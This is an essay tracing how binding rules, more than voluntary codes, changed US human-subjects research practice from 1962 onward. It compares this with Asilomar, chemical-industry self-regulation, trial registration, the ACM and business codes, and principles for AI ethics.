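Before 1962 a company could test a drug on people without notifying the FDA. Then thalidomide, a sedative approved in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects, including missing arms and legs. Doctors in the United States had been testing it on pregnant women with insomnia and morning sickness. According to Congress's auditing office, the episode helped bring about the drug amendments of 1962 (GAO, 1976).

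The amendments legally required investigators to tell people that a drug was experimental and to obtain their consent, or a representative's. But the investigator running the trial could skip consent if he considered it not feasible or, in his professional judgment, contrary to the patient's interests.

In August 1966 the FDA published a statement on how it would read the exception. The drug manufacturers' association replied to the commissioner that October, citing the congressional debate on the 1962 law. By 1973, in the version Katz and colleagues quote, the FDA required consent in "all but exceptional cases". Consent counted as "not feasible" only if the investigator could not communicate with the patient or reach a representative, as when a patient in a coma needed the drug at once. The other ground for not obtaining consent applied only if the information itself would seriously affect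 the patient's disease. An inspector could check the first condition afterwards, but the second still depended on the doctor's opinion.

The exception was probably never as necessary as Congress had assumed. When the FDA later rewrote its consent rules, two commenters wanted to keep separate standards for drugs and medical devices. FDA officials pointed out that neither could name a situation in which an investigator might reasonably find consent not feasible. The FDA still relied on the wording in 1990, when it gave its commissioner the power to declare consent "not feasible" for soldiers receiving experimental drugs in some combat situations. It revoked that rule in *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999).

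The FDA's control over drug testing was strongest before a trial began, though at first the agency did not require prior approval. From June 1963 sponsors had to submit their plans, but they could start testing immediately afterwards. In August 1970 the FDA began making them wait 30 days while it looked for safety problems.

After that, the FDA seldom checked. Before 1972 it had inspected about 40 investigators, all suspected of wrongdoing. Wider inspections then gave GAO a better picture of ordinary practice. Of 172 investigators whose consent procedures the FDA could assess, 67 (39 percent) had broken the rules, as had 26 of 52 doctors who sponsored their own trials.

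That is a poor record for a legal requirement more than ten years old. The 39 percent includes investigators who used defective forms, such as forms that appeared to release them from liability for negligence, so it is not the share who told their patients nothing. The FDA was also partly at fault. In 1978 its officials admitted that the regulation and the forms investigators had to sign described the consent rules differently, which may have contributed to the breaches.

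Few investigators were punished for breaking the rules. Between 1962 and GAO's review, the FDA referred four cases to the Justice Department, which prosecuted two investigators, both for submitting fraudulent data. From 1971 the FDA required a review committee for drug studies on people in hospitals, prisons and other institutions. By October 1974 its Bureau of Drugs had inspected 25 committees. Its Bureau of Biologics had inspected none and did not know that the regulations called for inspections. Two institutions that the FDA had scheduled for a visit turned out to have no committee.

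The law also did not protect people in non-drug research. ACHRE found that Senator Jacob Javits raised this gap with the surgeon general in June 1965, when NIH was already arguing about how to fill it.

### The Livingston report

In the late 1950s, NIH explored adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, for the outside research it funded. Frankel learned this by interviewing the officials involved for *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (1972). The effort failed largely because nobody could devise a single code to fit every kind of biomedical experiment, and NIH continued to leave researchers to their own standards and those of their institutions.

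James Shannon, NIH's director, grew uneasy with this arrangement after a university surgeon transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at his institution. Shannon thought the operation had no real prospect of helping the patient or producing new knowledge. Early in 1964 a group under Robert Livingston, an NIH official, began to study how institutions cleared such work and what NIH should do about it.

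Livingston's report of 4 November 1964 warned that clinical researchers had no generally accepted code, that the law was ambiguous, and that institutions differed conspicuously in what they tolerated. But the group advised NIH not to set standards, which it thought would "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. It said any code should come from a body outside the government. Shannon called this "wholly unsatisfactory". He took it to mean that what a scientist did in his own institution was none of the funding agency's business.

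The report gave nobody the power to withhold funding, but the disagreement over it shaped the policy that followed. Livingston's group reasonably objected to a detailed federal code, and Shannon largely agreed. In September 1965, Shannon told the National Advisory Health Council, a body of outside advisers, that existing codes suited the particular circumstances they were written for and did not apply generally. He therefore proposed to require that an investigator's peers review his plans before he began, but to leave the principles open.

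The Public Health Service also had a legal worry. It had helped pay for the cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn, and when someone sued the hospital, the hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence. The Service refused, and the parties later settled. At the September meeting one participant warned that if the case came to court, the Service would "look pretty bad" for having no way of even noticing such problems. Shannon called keeping the government out of trouble a minor responsibility and encouraging sound research the major one. Still, NIH now had a reason to supervise investigators that the Nuremberg Code had never given it, because it might have to answer in court for their conduct.

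### A committee for every grant

On 8 February 1966 the surgeon general, William Stewart, made the council's advice a grant condition. The Service would not award, renew or continue a grant for research on people unless a committee of the investigator's associates had first reviewed his judgment. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

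In July, *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) extended the policy to training and demonstration projects. Institutions had to keep written records of the reviews and documentary evidence of consent, and nobody could review a project in which he had a vested interest. Each institution also had to submit an assurance, a written promise describing how its committee would work. After 1 November, the Service would not consider an institution's application for research on people unless it had approved that institution's assurance.

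Institutions complied in large numbers. In the Boston University survey of 1962, nine of 52 medical departments had a written procedure, and Frankel adds that two of the nine applied to all clinical research. By 1973, according to Katz and colleagues, more than 700 institutions had set up committees to satisfy federal requirements. In one survey they cite, 85 percent of committees reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, including work the government did not fund. The 1962 figures are for departments and the later ones are for institutions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. A threat to their grants led institutions to set up hundreds of committees within seven years, after years of published codes had left most departments without a procedure.

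The threat of losing funding worked because so much research depended on it. In 1970 NIH awarded more than 11,000 research grants, and slightly over 30 percent of them involved human subjects.

The Service could make institutions appoint committees more easily than it could make those committees critical. The members were the investigator's colleagues and could expect him to judge their work some day. The Service also retreated on some points. In December 1966 Stewart told institutions that many questionnaires and personality tests might not require a subject's fully informed consent, or even his knowledge that he was taking part. In March 1967, after some institutions complained of the burden, the Service stopped requiring them to certify that a committee had reviewed each application. It restored the requirement in 1969 and explained at more length than before what consent meant.

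In 1971 HEW published a guide that applied the policy to all research it supported through grants and contracts. The secretary could end a grant if an institution seriously failed to comply. He could also question whether an institution or researcher should receive future funding, based on how they had treated people in studies HEW had not funded.

The guide was much weaker on consent. It listed what a subject should be told, including the procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, and the freedom to withdraw. But it let committees decide whether consent after the fact was enough, a broad exception that Katz and colleagues wrote "almost staggers the imagination". It also allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risk with their own patients. Since most medical research took place between doctors and patients, this discretion could apply to nearly all of it.

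### What researchers and patients reported

In *Research on Human Subjects* (1973), Barber, Lally and colleagues tried to measure how researchers behaved under the new system. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of biomedical research institutions, then questioned about 350 researchers who used human subjects. They also asked respondents whether they would approve hypothetical studies, which was useful because everyone judged the same cases and nobody had to admit to wrongdoing.

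Barber doubted the standards of a minority of researchers, who would accept poor consent or a poor balance of risks against benefits. These permissive researchers were more likely to be relative failures as scientists, which suggests that the pressure to succeed contributed to their permissiveness. Few researchers had received much training in research ethics. The committees did a fairly good job overall, but those at medical schools, where much of the research took place, were not among the better ones.

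In the two institutions that Barber's team studied closely, studies that were riskier relative to their likely benefit to subjects were almost twice as likely as others to draw more than three-quarters of their subjects from hospital wards and clinics. Patients there were usually poorer than private patients. In 15 percent of the institutions in the national sample, some clinical research still received no committee review.

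A committee's approval did not guarantee that patients knew what was happening to them. For *Human Subjects in Medical Experimentation* (1975), the sociologist Bradford Gray interviewed 51 women who had taken part in a study of a drug for inducing labour. The hospital had a review committee, and the study used a signed consent form. Twenty of the women (39 percent) learned from Gray's interview that they had been research subjects.

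This was one study at one hospital, and labour is a bad time to read and understand a consent form. That difficulty also makes the case a good test of committee review, because the problem could be discovered only by asking the women. A committee reading the plan would have seen a consent form and had no reason to object.

### The verdict of 1973

HEW also asked the panel it appointed after the Tuskegee story broke to judge the whole system of protection. The panel described codes as "unelaborated tablets of exhortation", a description taken from a 1969 essay by Jay Katz. Katz argued that such codes would do little to guide investigators' daily behaviour, for two reasons. They are short and come without commentary, so readers can interpret them as they like. They also describe ideal practice, which "invite[s] judicious and injudicious neglect".

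The second reason deserves more attention because a conscientious researcher who cannot follow a code to the letter learns to treat it as an aspiration. An unscrupulous one can then claim to do the same. The panel wanted committees to publish their decisions and reasons so that other committees could learn from them, much as judges build up the common law case by case.

Katz and colleagues considered committee review an important advance on codes and wanted to keep it, but they found no effective procedure for dealing with anyone who ignored it. NIH's Division of Research Grants was responsible for detecting breaches, but its staff were "probably the last persons to hear" of them. Committees had no duty to report violations and no power to discipline anyone. HEW had not said which breaches would bring which penalties. The only penalty available was to cut off funding to an institution or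 researcher, which was so severe that it was difficult to use for minor breaches such as a missing signature.

The panel therefore proposed a permanent national board, independent of HEW, to make and oversee the rules for all federally funded research. It doubted that a department could dispassionately regulate research that it also conducted and paid for. Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a bill for a similar board that could have sought court injunctions against experiments.

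Many doctors opposed outside oversight. In 1968 the surgeon Owen Wangensteen urged the Senate to leave ethical decisions to the researchers, who had "wrestled with the problem day and night", and warned against "well-intentioned but meddlesome intruders". He was right that researchers knew more about their experiments than any outsider, but that knowledge did not ensure that they protected their subjects. The officials who ran the Tuskegee study knew more about it than anyone else, and they had let it continue for forty years.

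### Regulations and a statute

HEW issued its policy as formal regulations on 30 May 1974. No department-funded study on people could begin until an institutional review board (IRB) had approved it and the institution had certified the approval. A board needed at least five members from varied backgrounds, who could not all come from the institution or from one profession. A member with a conflicting interest could provide information but not otherwise take part in the review. The board had to find that any risk was worth taking and that subjects would give legally effective informed consent. It then had to keep the study under review.

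Six weeks later the National Research Act put the requirement into a statute. An institution that applied under the Public Health Service Act for a grant or contract for research on people now had to show that it had a board. HEW could no longer drop the system if universities complained. But Congress set up a National Commission to study the problem and make recommendations, instead of the independent regulator the panel had wanted.

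The Commission's report on review boards, printed in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's (HEW) *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), shows how the department used its new powers. By August 1977 it had approved standing assurances from 534 institutions. An office at NIH read the assurances, sometimes demanded changes to a board's membership or procedures, and visited 30 to 40 institutions a year, but it did not ask to see consent forms. In the four years after the regulations appeared, HEW terminated no grant or contract for noncompliance.

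The threat of a sanction can change conduct even if no one carries it out. Universities knew what they stood to lose, and the growth in committees after 1966 suggests they took the threat seriously. But the FDA's inspections had found many breaches among drug investigators, so some of HEW's grantees probably deserved a penalty too. The office probably did not find their breaches, or preferred to correct them by letter.

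### What the review boards changed

The Commission hired the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to find out what the boards did. The researchers took a probability sample of 61 institutions and studied the proposals their boards had reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. They interviewed about 3,900 people, including more than 2,000 investigators, over 800 board members and others who knew the boards well, and almost 1,000 subjects or people who had consented for them.

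The average board reviewed 43 proposals a year. Investigators reported that boards had asked for more information or changes on more than half of all proposals. About a quarter of proposals had changes concerning consent, and only three or four percent had changes to reduce risk or discomfort.

The Atomic Energy Commission's isotope committees had done almost the reverse, cutting doses and neglecting consent. To see whether the changes had improved what subjects were told, the researchers compared consent forms before and after review. They found no significant difference in how complete or readable the forms were, even among those the boards had changed.

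Only 18 percent of the consent forms covered all or nearly all of six basic points, such as the purpose of the research, its risks and the freedom to withdraw. Thirty percent did not mention risk. No more than 15 percent were written as simply as *Time* magazine.

The boards that most often demanded changes to consent forms also received more complete forms in the first place. Perhaps researchers at those institutions had learned what their board would accept and wrote better forms to avoid delay. If so, the board had improved practice in a way that the before-and-after comparison would miss. But it is equally possible that the same institutions had both careful researchers and careful boards.

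Ninety-eight percent of the subjects interviewed felt that they had taken part voluntarily, though one in ten had not understood that they would be in research. These figures are probably too favourable, because investigators decided whether to pass on the invitation to be interviewed, and only subjects who sent back a postcard gave interviews.

Boards knew little about what happened after they approved a study. In the previous year, a quarter of boards had learned of research that had gone ahead without review or departed substantially from the approved plan. More than a third had at some time sent someone to observe a study.

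Wangensteen had feared meddling, and a quarter of biomedical investigators did consider review an unwarranted intrusion. Forty-three percent thought it had impeded research at their institution to some extent, but 99 percent agreed that it had protected subjects at least to some extent. Within about ten years of the first grant condition, researchers had come to accept outside review of their judgment. Their opinions are better evidence of that acceptance than of any protection for subjects, since the consent forms had not improved.

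### Prisons

Prison research changed more visibly. In the early 1970s drug companies did most first-stage testing of new drugs on prisoners. HEW expressed particular concern for people with limited freedom in its 1971 guide, but it kept no list of the prisons where it paid for research, and the FDA kept no list of the prisons where drug trials took place. The official in charge answered "None, to date" when the journalist Jessica Mitford asked whether HEW had ever acted to enforce its guidelines in a prison.

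In November 1978, after the National Commission had reported on prisoners, HEW issued rules that limited the prisoner research it would fund to studies of imprisonment and prisons, studies of conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and research on treatments likely to benefit the subjects. Testing a new drug's side effects on healthy inmates did not qualify. By the early 1980s drug companies had largely moved such tests to paid volunteers outside prison.

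Bad publicity, lawsuits and prison authorities who no longer wanted the trouble probably did more than the federal rule to end drug companies' testing in prisons. The rule covered only research that HEW conducted or funded, and companies paid for most of the drug tests themselves. The FDA issued a similar restriction for drug trials in 1980, then suspended it after prisoners who wanted to keep taking part sued. The companies left despite the suspension, although the prospect of an FDA ban must have made prisons look like a poor long-term investment.

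### The revision of 1981 and the first big suspensions

In January 1981 the department, now renamed Health and Human Services, revised its regulations and filled some of the gaps that the 1973 panel had found. A board could now suspend or end its approval of a study that broke the board's requirements or caused unexpected serious harm. The regulations also required that serious or continuing noncompliance be reported to the department. The FDA issued its own consent rules at the same time and said it did not expect investigators to find the two sets of rules confusing. Under its companion rules for boards, the FDA could stop a failing board from approving new studies and stop the board's current studies from taking new subjects.

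HEW had required boards to review all research on people at the institutions it funded, whoever paid for it, but the 1981 regulations required review only of research that the department conducted or funded. As a result, according to the National Academies, federal protections do not apply to a study that no participating agency conducts or pays for, unless the FDA regulates it.

Individual researchers could now lose grants for breaking the rules. In 1981 NIH took grants away from Martin Cline of the University of California at Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his review board's approval. But major universities had little to fear until the end of the century. In May 1999 the federal office that oversaw review boards halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Duke University Medical Center for several days because of failings in its review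 system. In July 2001 the office's successor did the same at Johns Hopkins University, weeks after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study.

A course timeline from Columbia University (2000) lists the "shut downs" of 1999 and 2000 among the field's landmarks, alongside the National Research Act and the successors to the Nuremberg-era codes. The shutdowns came 33 years after the first grant condition and 25 years after the regulations. They also stopped the work of many researchers who had done nothing wrong, which was unfair to them and to patients hoping for new treatments. But stopping so much work made the sanction hard for a university's leaders to ignore, whereas a reprimand to one investigator would have affected them little.

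### Whose words were in the law

The Nuremberg Code might still have mattered if it supplied the language of these laws. Moreno argues that the Code slowly entered government policy while most doctors were ignoring it. But Leonard Glantz, a health lawyer, examined American statutes and regulations in a 1992 essay and concluded that the Code had had little effect on them.

Some official wording supports Moreno. In January 1968 NASA's Ames Research Center in California required researchers to explain "the nature, duration, and purpose" of a study, how they would conduct it, and all foreseeable risks, inconveniences and discomforts. This follows the Code's first point almost phrase by phrase. But as ACHRE notes, the centre's director could waive consent for test pilots and astronauts, or if obtaining it would seriously hamper the research. Ames also had a review board, which in 1969 recommended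 rewording the consent form for a study of blood flow in the brain to tell patients that a puncture of an artery was for research and was not part of their treatment. The rule already required an honest explanation, but no one noticed that patients were not getting one until the board read the form.

HEW's regulations used codes more directly. To obtain a standing assurance, an institution had to state the principles it would follow, and could adopt an existing code to do so. HEW regarded its own rules as procedures and left the choice of ethical principles to the institution. Hundreds of universities and hospitals declared a set of principles, often borrowed from the older codes, because they could not get federal money without one.

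Glantz has the better case on how the system worked. According to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), the Nuremberg principles placed primary responsibility on the investigator. The National Commission instead started from the premise that investigators should not decide alone, because their pursuit of knowledge could conflict with their subjects' welfare. Review boards, assurances and the threat of losing funding came from NIH's experience at its own hospital and from Shannon's alarm about transplants and lawsuits, not from the Code, which NIH had already considered and set aside.

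Even the consent requirement had sources other than the Nuremberg Code. In 1935, the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that doctors must experiment only with the knowledge and consent of the patient or those responsible for him. Unlike the Code, the federal rules let a representative consent for someone else. George Annas found that when American judges eventually began to cite the Code, they treated it as a document about nontherapeutic experiments, so it offered little to most patients in research.

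It is still plausible that the Code had the slow influence Moreno describes on the idea that subjects must understand what they agree to. The Code stated that idea more forcefully than any earlier American rule. But boards found this part of the law the hardest to put into practice. They could refuse to approve a study without a consent form, and they did demand changes to the forms, but the Commission's survey found that these changes did not make the forms easier to understand.

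## Codes in other fields, from the 1975 Asilomar conference to AI ethics principles

Grant conditions changed how American hospitals reviewed research after codes had changed little for years. But few people measured what medical researchers did both before and after a new rule. Other professions and industries have also tried voluntary codes, and some have better data, such as factory emissions that companies had to report by law and a public register that grew week by week.

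### A pause that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the problem. Their open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July, asked researchers to put off the most dangerous experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

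The protests are part of what makes this the strongest example of a voluntary rule changing what scientists did. A biologist who thought the fears were exaggerated but put off an experiment because of the letter was acting against his own judgment, whereas a doctor who had always asked healthy volunteers for consent did nothing differently after Nuremberg.

Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the claim of universal compliance rests on the absence of any known breach. The claim is still believable, because a biologist who secretly broke the pause would have gained little from a result he could not publish without revealing the breach.

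Several things made the pause easier to keep than the Nuremberg Code. The technique was only a few years old and few laboratories could yet use it, as Katja Grace points out in a report on the conference. The letter also named particular kinds of experiment, so a researcher could not easily claim that his work was something else, as doctors did when they called an experiment treatment. The pause was short, since the conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. Laboratory workers would probably have been the first to catch anything that escaped, whereas the doctors who injected patients with plutonium or cancer cells took no such risk.

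NIH, the main funder, was also involved from the start. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, Berg's group recommended the pause, the conference, and an NIH committee to draft guidelines for the research. All three happened, and NIH sponsored the conference. The 153 attendees included sixteen journalists and four lawyers, and the rest were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists. They agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, ten years after it began requiring committee review of research on people.

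Biologists relied on voluntary rules for less than two years, knowing throughout that their main funder was writing binding ones. The episode shows that scientists can keep a demanding promise for some months without a penalty for breaking it. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have done over ten years, or if the experiments could have led to a profitable product.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

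The chemical industry adopted its code to repair its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

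The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone.

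King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because larger American factories had been reporting their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

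King and Lenox adjusted the raw emissions totals because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and big plants emit more than small ones. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions measured how dirty the facility was for its size and type.

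The companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors. After the programme started, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox used a stricter model, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that model relied only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. King and Lenox urged caution about saying that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

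The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Many members cut their pollution after joining Responsible Care, but only the comparison with non-members shows that joining was probably not the cause. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

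More charitable readings are possible. If members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have improved things that the emissions data did not cover, such as preparation for accidents. Or it may have improved the conduct of non-members instead, by drawing public attention to them.

King and Lenox's explanation is that membership gave companies a "smoke screen", because outsiders could see who belonged but could not easily tell which members were making an effort. A poor performer could share in the programme's good name while leaving the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces the difficulty to the fact that the whole industry often bears costs that an individual company caused. Such a company has much less reason to follow a code than to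 want one to exist.

The nuclear power industry also regulated itself, apparently with more success. Its plant safety institute was backed by a government regulator, which King and Lenox call, in the scholar Joseph Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. King came to think that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. According to a federal report he cites in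 Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is encouraging, but it is a judgment about how the programme changed, and it does not compare the emissions of members and non-members after the change, as the original study did for the period before it.

### When journals refused unregistered trials

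In medicine, the later introduction of trial registration came close to a proper before-and-after test. A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three successful ones can make a poor drug look good. If every trial is listed in a public register before it starts, other researchers can see which results are missing. Specialists in medical evidence had been calling for registration since at least 1986.

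A 1997 US act already required sponsors to register trials that tested whether an experimental drug worked against a serious or life-threatening condition. The government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Sponsors could also register other trials there, but they did not have to.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. Researchers who began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register their trials first, and those with trials already under way had until 13 September.

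Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries shortly before and after the deadlines.

| Trials on the register | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Treatment trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Treatment trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
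| All trials, including observational studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The total rose by 73 percent in less than five months, with most of the increase just before and after 13 September. Public anger about the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil, whose makers were accused of hiding safety problems, would not explain a surge around the editors' deadline, though it might have led companies to register more trials anyway. The 1997 act would not explain the surge either, because it did not apply to many of the new entries. The number of registered company studies that fell outside the act, because they did not involve an application to test an experimental drug, rose from 77 to 1,348.

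Universities and foundations reacted most sharply, registering almost eighteen times as many trials in October as in May. The editors were threatening to withhold publication, which academic careers depend on. Part of the jump was a backlog of older trials, but registration did not drop back to its old level afterwards. By April 2007 the register held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week, according to *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007). The editors wrote that registration had become the rule rather than the exception in three years.

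The register also shows how a company can obey a law while disclosing little. The act required sponsors to name the treatment but set no standard for how informative the name had to be. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries used a vague phrase such as "investigational drug". The journals did not accept uninformative entries, and by October only one of Merck's 184 entries was still vague. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer changed less, with 21 and 11 percent of their entries still vague.

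Companies also disclosed less where the register made a field optional, leaving the main outcome blank in 24 percent of the treatment trials they added that summer. Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239. A company that has not named its main outcome in advance can later pick the most flattering result. Zarin and colleagues conclude that registering is not in itself a good sign that a sponsor is following the policy.

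Viergever (2015) analysed 186,523 trials from 16 registers and found that registration had also grown unevenly across regions. The paper argued that global rules needed local measures to support them.

Henry Beecher's proposal that journals refuse unethical research would have penalised researchers only after the experiment. The 2005 policy largely avoided this problem for new trials, because researchers who wanted to publish later had to register the trial before enrolling the first patient. Editors could also check registration easily by searching a database, which they cannot do to find out whether patients understood what they had agreed to.

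### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional association in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decision making, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works as one in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

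Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company built its culture on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

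The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it.

With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a manager waiting for an answer. The control group had heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. If that appeal made some participants more careful, the code had less room to change their answers.

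More importantly, reading a code once cannot reproduce the effects of living with it for years. Nobody in the experiment had been trained in the code, seen a colleague disciplined under it, or used it to argue with a manager. A survey of individual choices would also miss uses like Peter Buxtun's, who used the Nuremberg Code to back up a complaint about Tuskegee.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that developers behave badly because nobody has shown them the right principles. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, so most had not seen its principles before. Yet those who were shown the code answered much as those who were not.

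None of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more likely to do so. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign students to know the story. But a case in which real people were caught may be more memorable than a principle.

### What company codes do

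An employer has more power over its staff than a professional association has over its members, so company codes ought to be more likely to change conduct. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether such codes work. About 35 percent of the studies found that codes were effective, 16 percent found a weak benefit, 33 percent found no significant relationship and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

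These results can't simply be counted for and against codes, because the studies defined codes and success differently, and 61 percent of them relied on people's perceptions of practice. Employees of a company with a well-advertised code may believe, without much evidence, that their colleagues behave better. Only five of the 79 studies were laboratory experiments. In one from 1979, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Those who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour paid fewer. The letter may have done more than the ACM's code partly because a president can promote or dismiss people.

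*Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examines whether a company has a code, what the code contains, how often and how well the company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers support it. Together, these factors accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the unethical behaviour that employees observed, but the existence of a code explained very little by itself.

Two meta-analyses found that enforcement helped, but they differ on whether codes have an effect on their own. One, which the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt cites in his work on AI ethics, found no detectable effect unless companies built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. The other, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a doctoral dissertation, reports a positive effect from codes as well as from enforcement and support by top managers.

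In *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, Koetz and Hudson (2025) asked 374 people about a manager who receives a gift from a prospective supplier. The experiment varied the rule, the punishment and the behaviour of colleagues separately. The manager's company had a code that either clearly told staff to return such gifts or was worded only in general terms. Breaking the rules could lead either to dismissal or prosecution, or just to a warning and training. The manager's colleagues either returned all gifts or accepted them.

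Colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect. Where colleagues took gifts, a clear rule with a strong penalty reduced people's willingness to do the same, but a clear rule without one did not. Strong punishment without a clear rule could backfire. Participants were again stating their intentions, and deciding whether to accept a gift is much simpler than deciding whether a dying patient can consent. Still, the result fits what happened on hospital wards, where researchers tended to treat patients as the doctors around them did.

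### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, public and private bodies had issued at least 84 statements of AI ethics principles (Mittelstadt, 2019, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*). Reviewers had noticed that many of them resembled the four standard principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Since those principles had influenced medicine, it seemed reasonable to hope that similar ones would guide AI.

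Mittelstadt thinks the hope is premature because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and must put the patient's interests first, while a company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history and a detailed idea of what makes a good doctor, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and need no licence. Hospitals have well-tested ways of applying a principle to a particular patient, through ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases, but a company that promises to be "fair" has to work out for itself what fairness requires. Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise, but a developer whom the ACM expels can go on working.

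This describes medicine in 2019 well, but American doctors already had much of it in 1947, including a common aim, an ancient tradition, licensing boards and malpractice law. Researchers still ignored the Nuremberg Code. Mittelstadt concedes that medicine's standards did not entirely prevent abuse, and that its worst failures often led to reform. A harder problem for his argument is that this history leaves unclear how much each of the four supports contributed.

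The aim that doctors and patients share did little for research subjects. Chester Southam wanted to know how sick people's bodies reject cancer cells, and the patients in Brooklyn did not need the answer. A doctor's duty to his patients even made some abuses easier, because patients who trusted him to act in their interest did not think to ask whether he was experimenting on them. Of all the parts of medicine, research most resembles AI development, because in both the people who take the risk and the people who want the result have different interests.

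Medicine's professional history offered no better protection. The Hippocratic tradition made doctors confident in their own judgment, which is partly why they resisted outside rules for so long.

The proven methods for applying principles that Mittelstadt admires came late in medical research and were largely a product of enforcement. Hospitals set up review committees in large numbers only once they could lose grants for not having them. AI companies might develop equivalent methods under enforcement too.

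Legal accountability is the factor most likely to have mattered, but only where somebody used it. Licensing boards existed throughout the period but hardly ever disciplined a researcher. New York's action against Southam was a rare exception.

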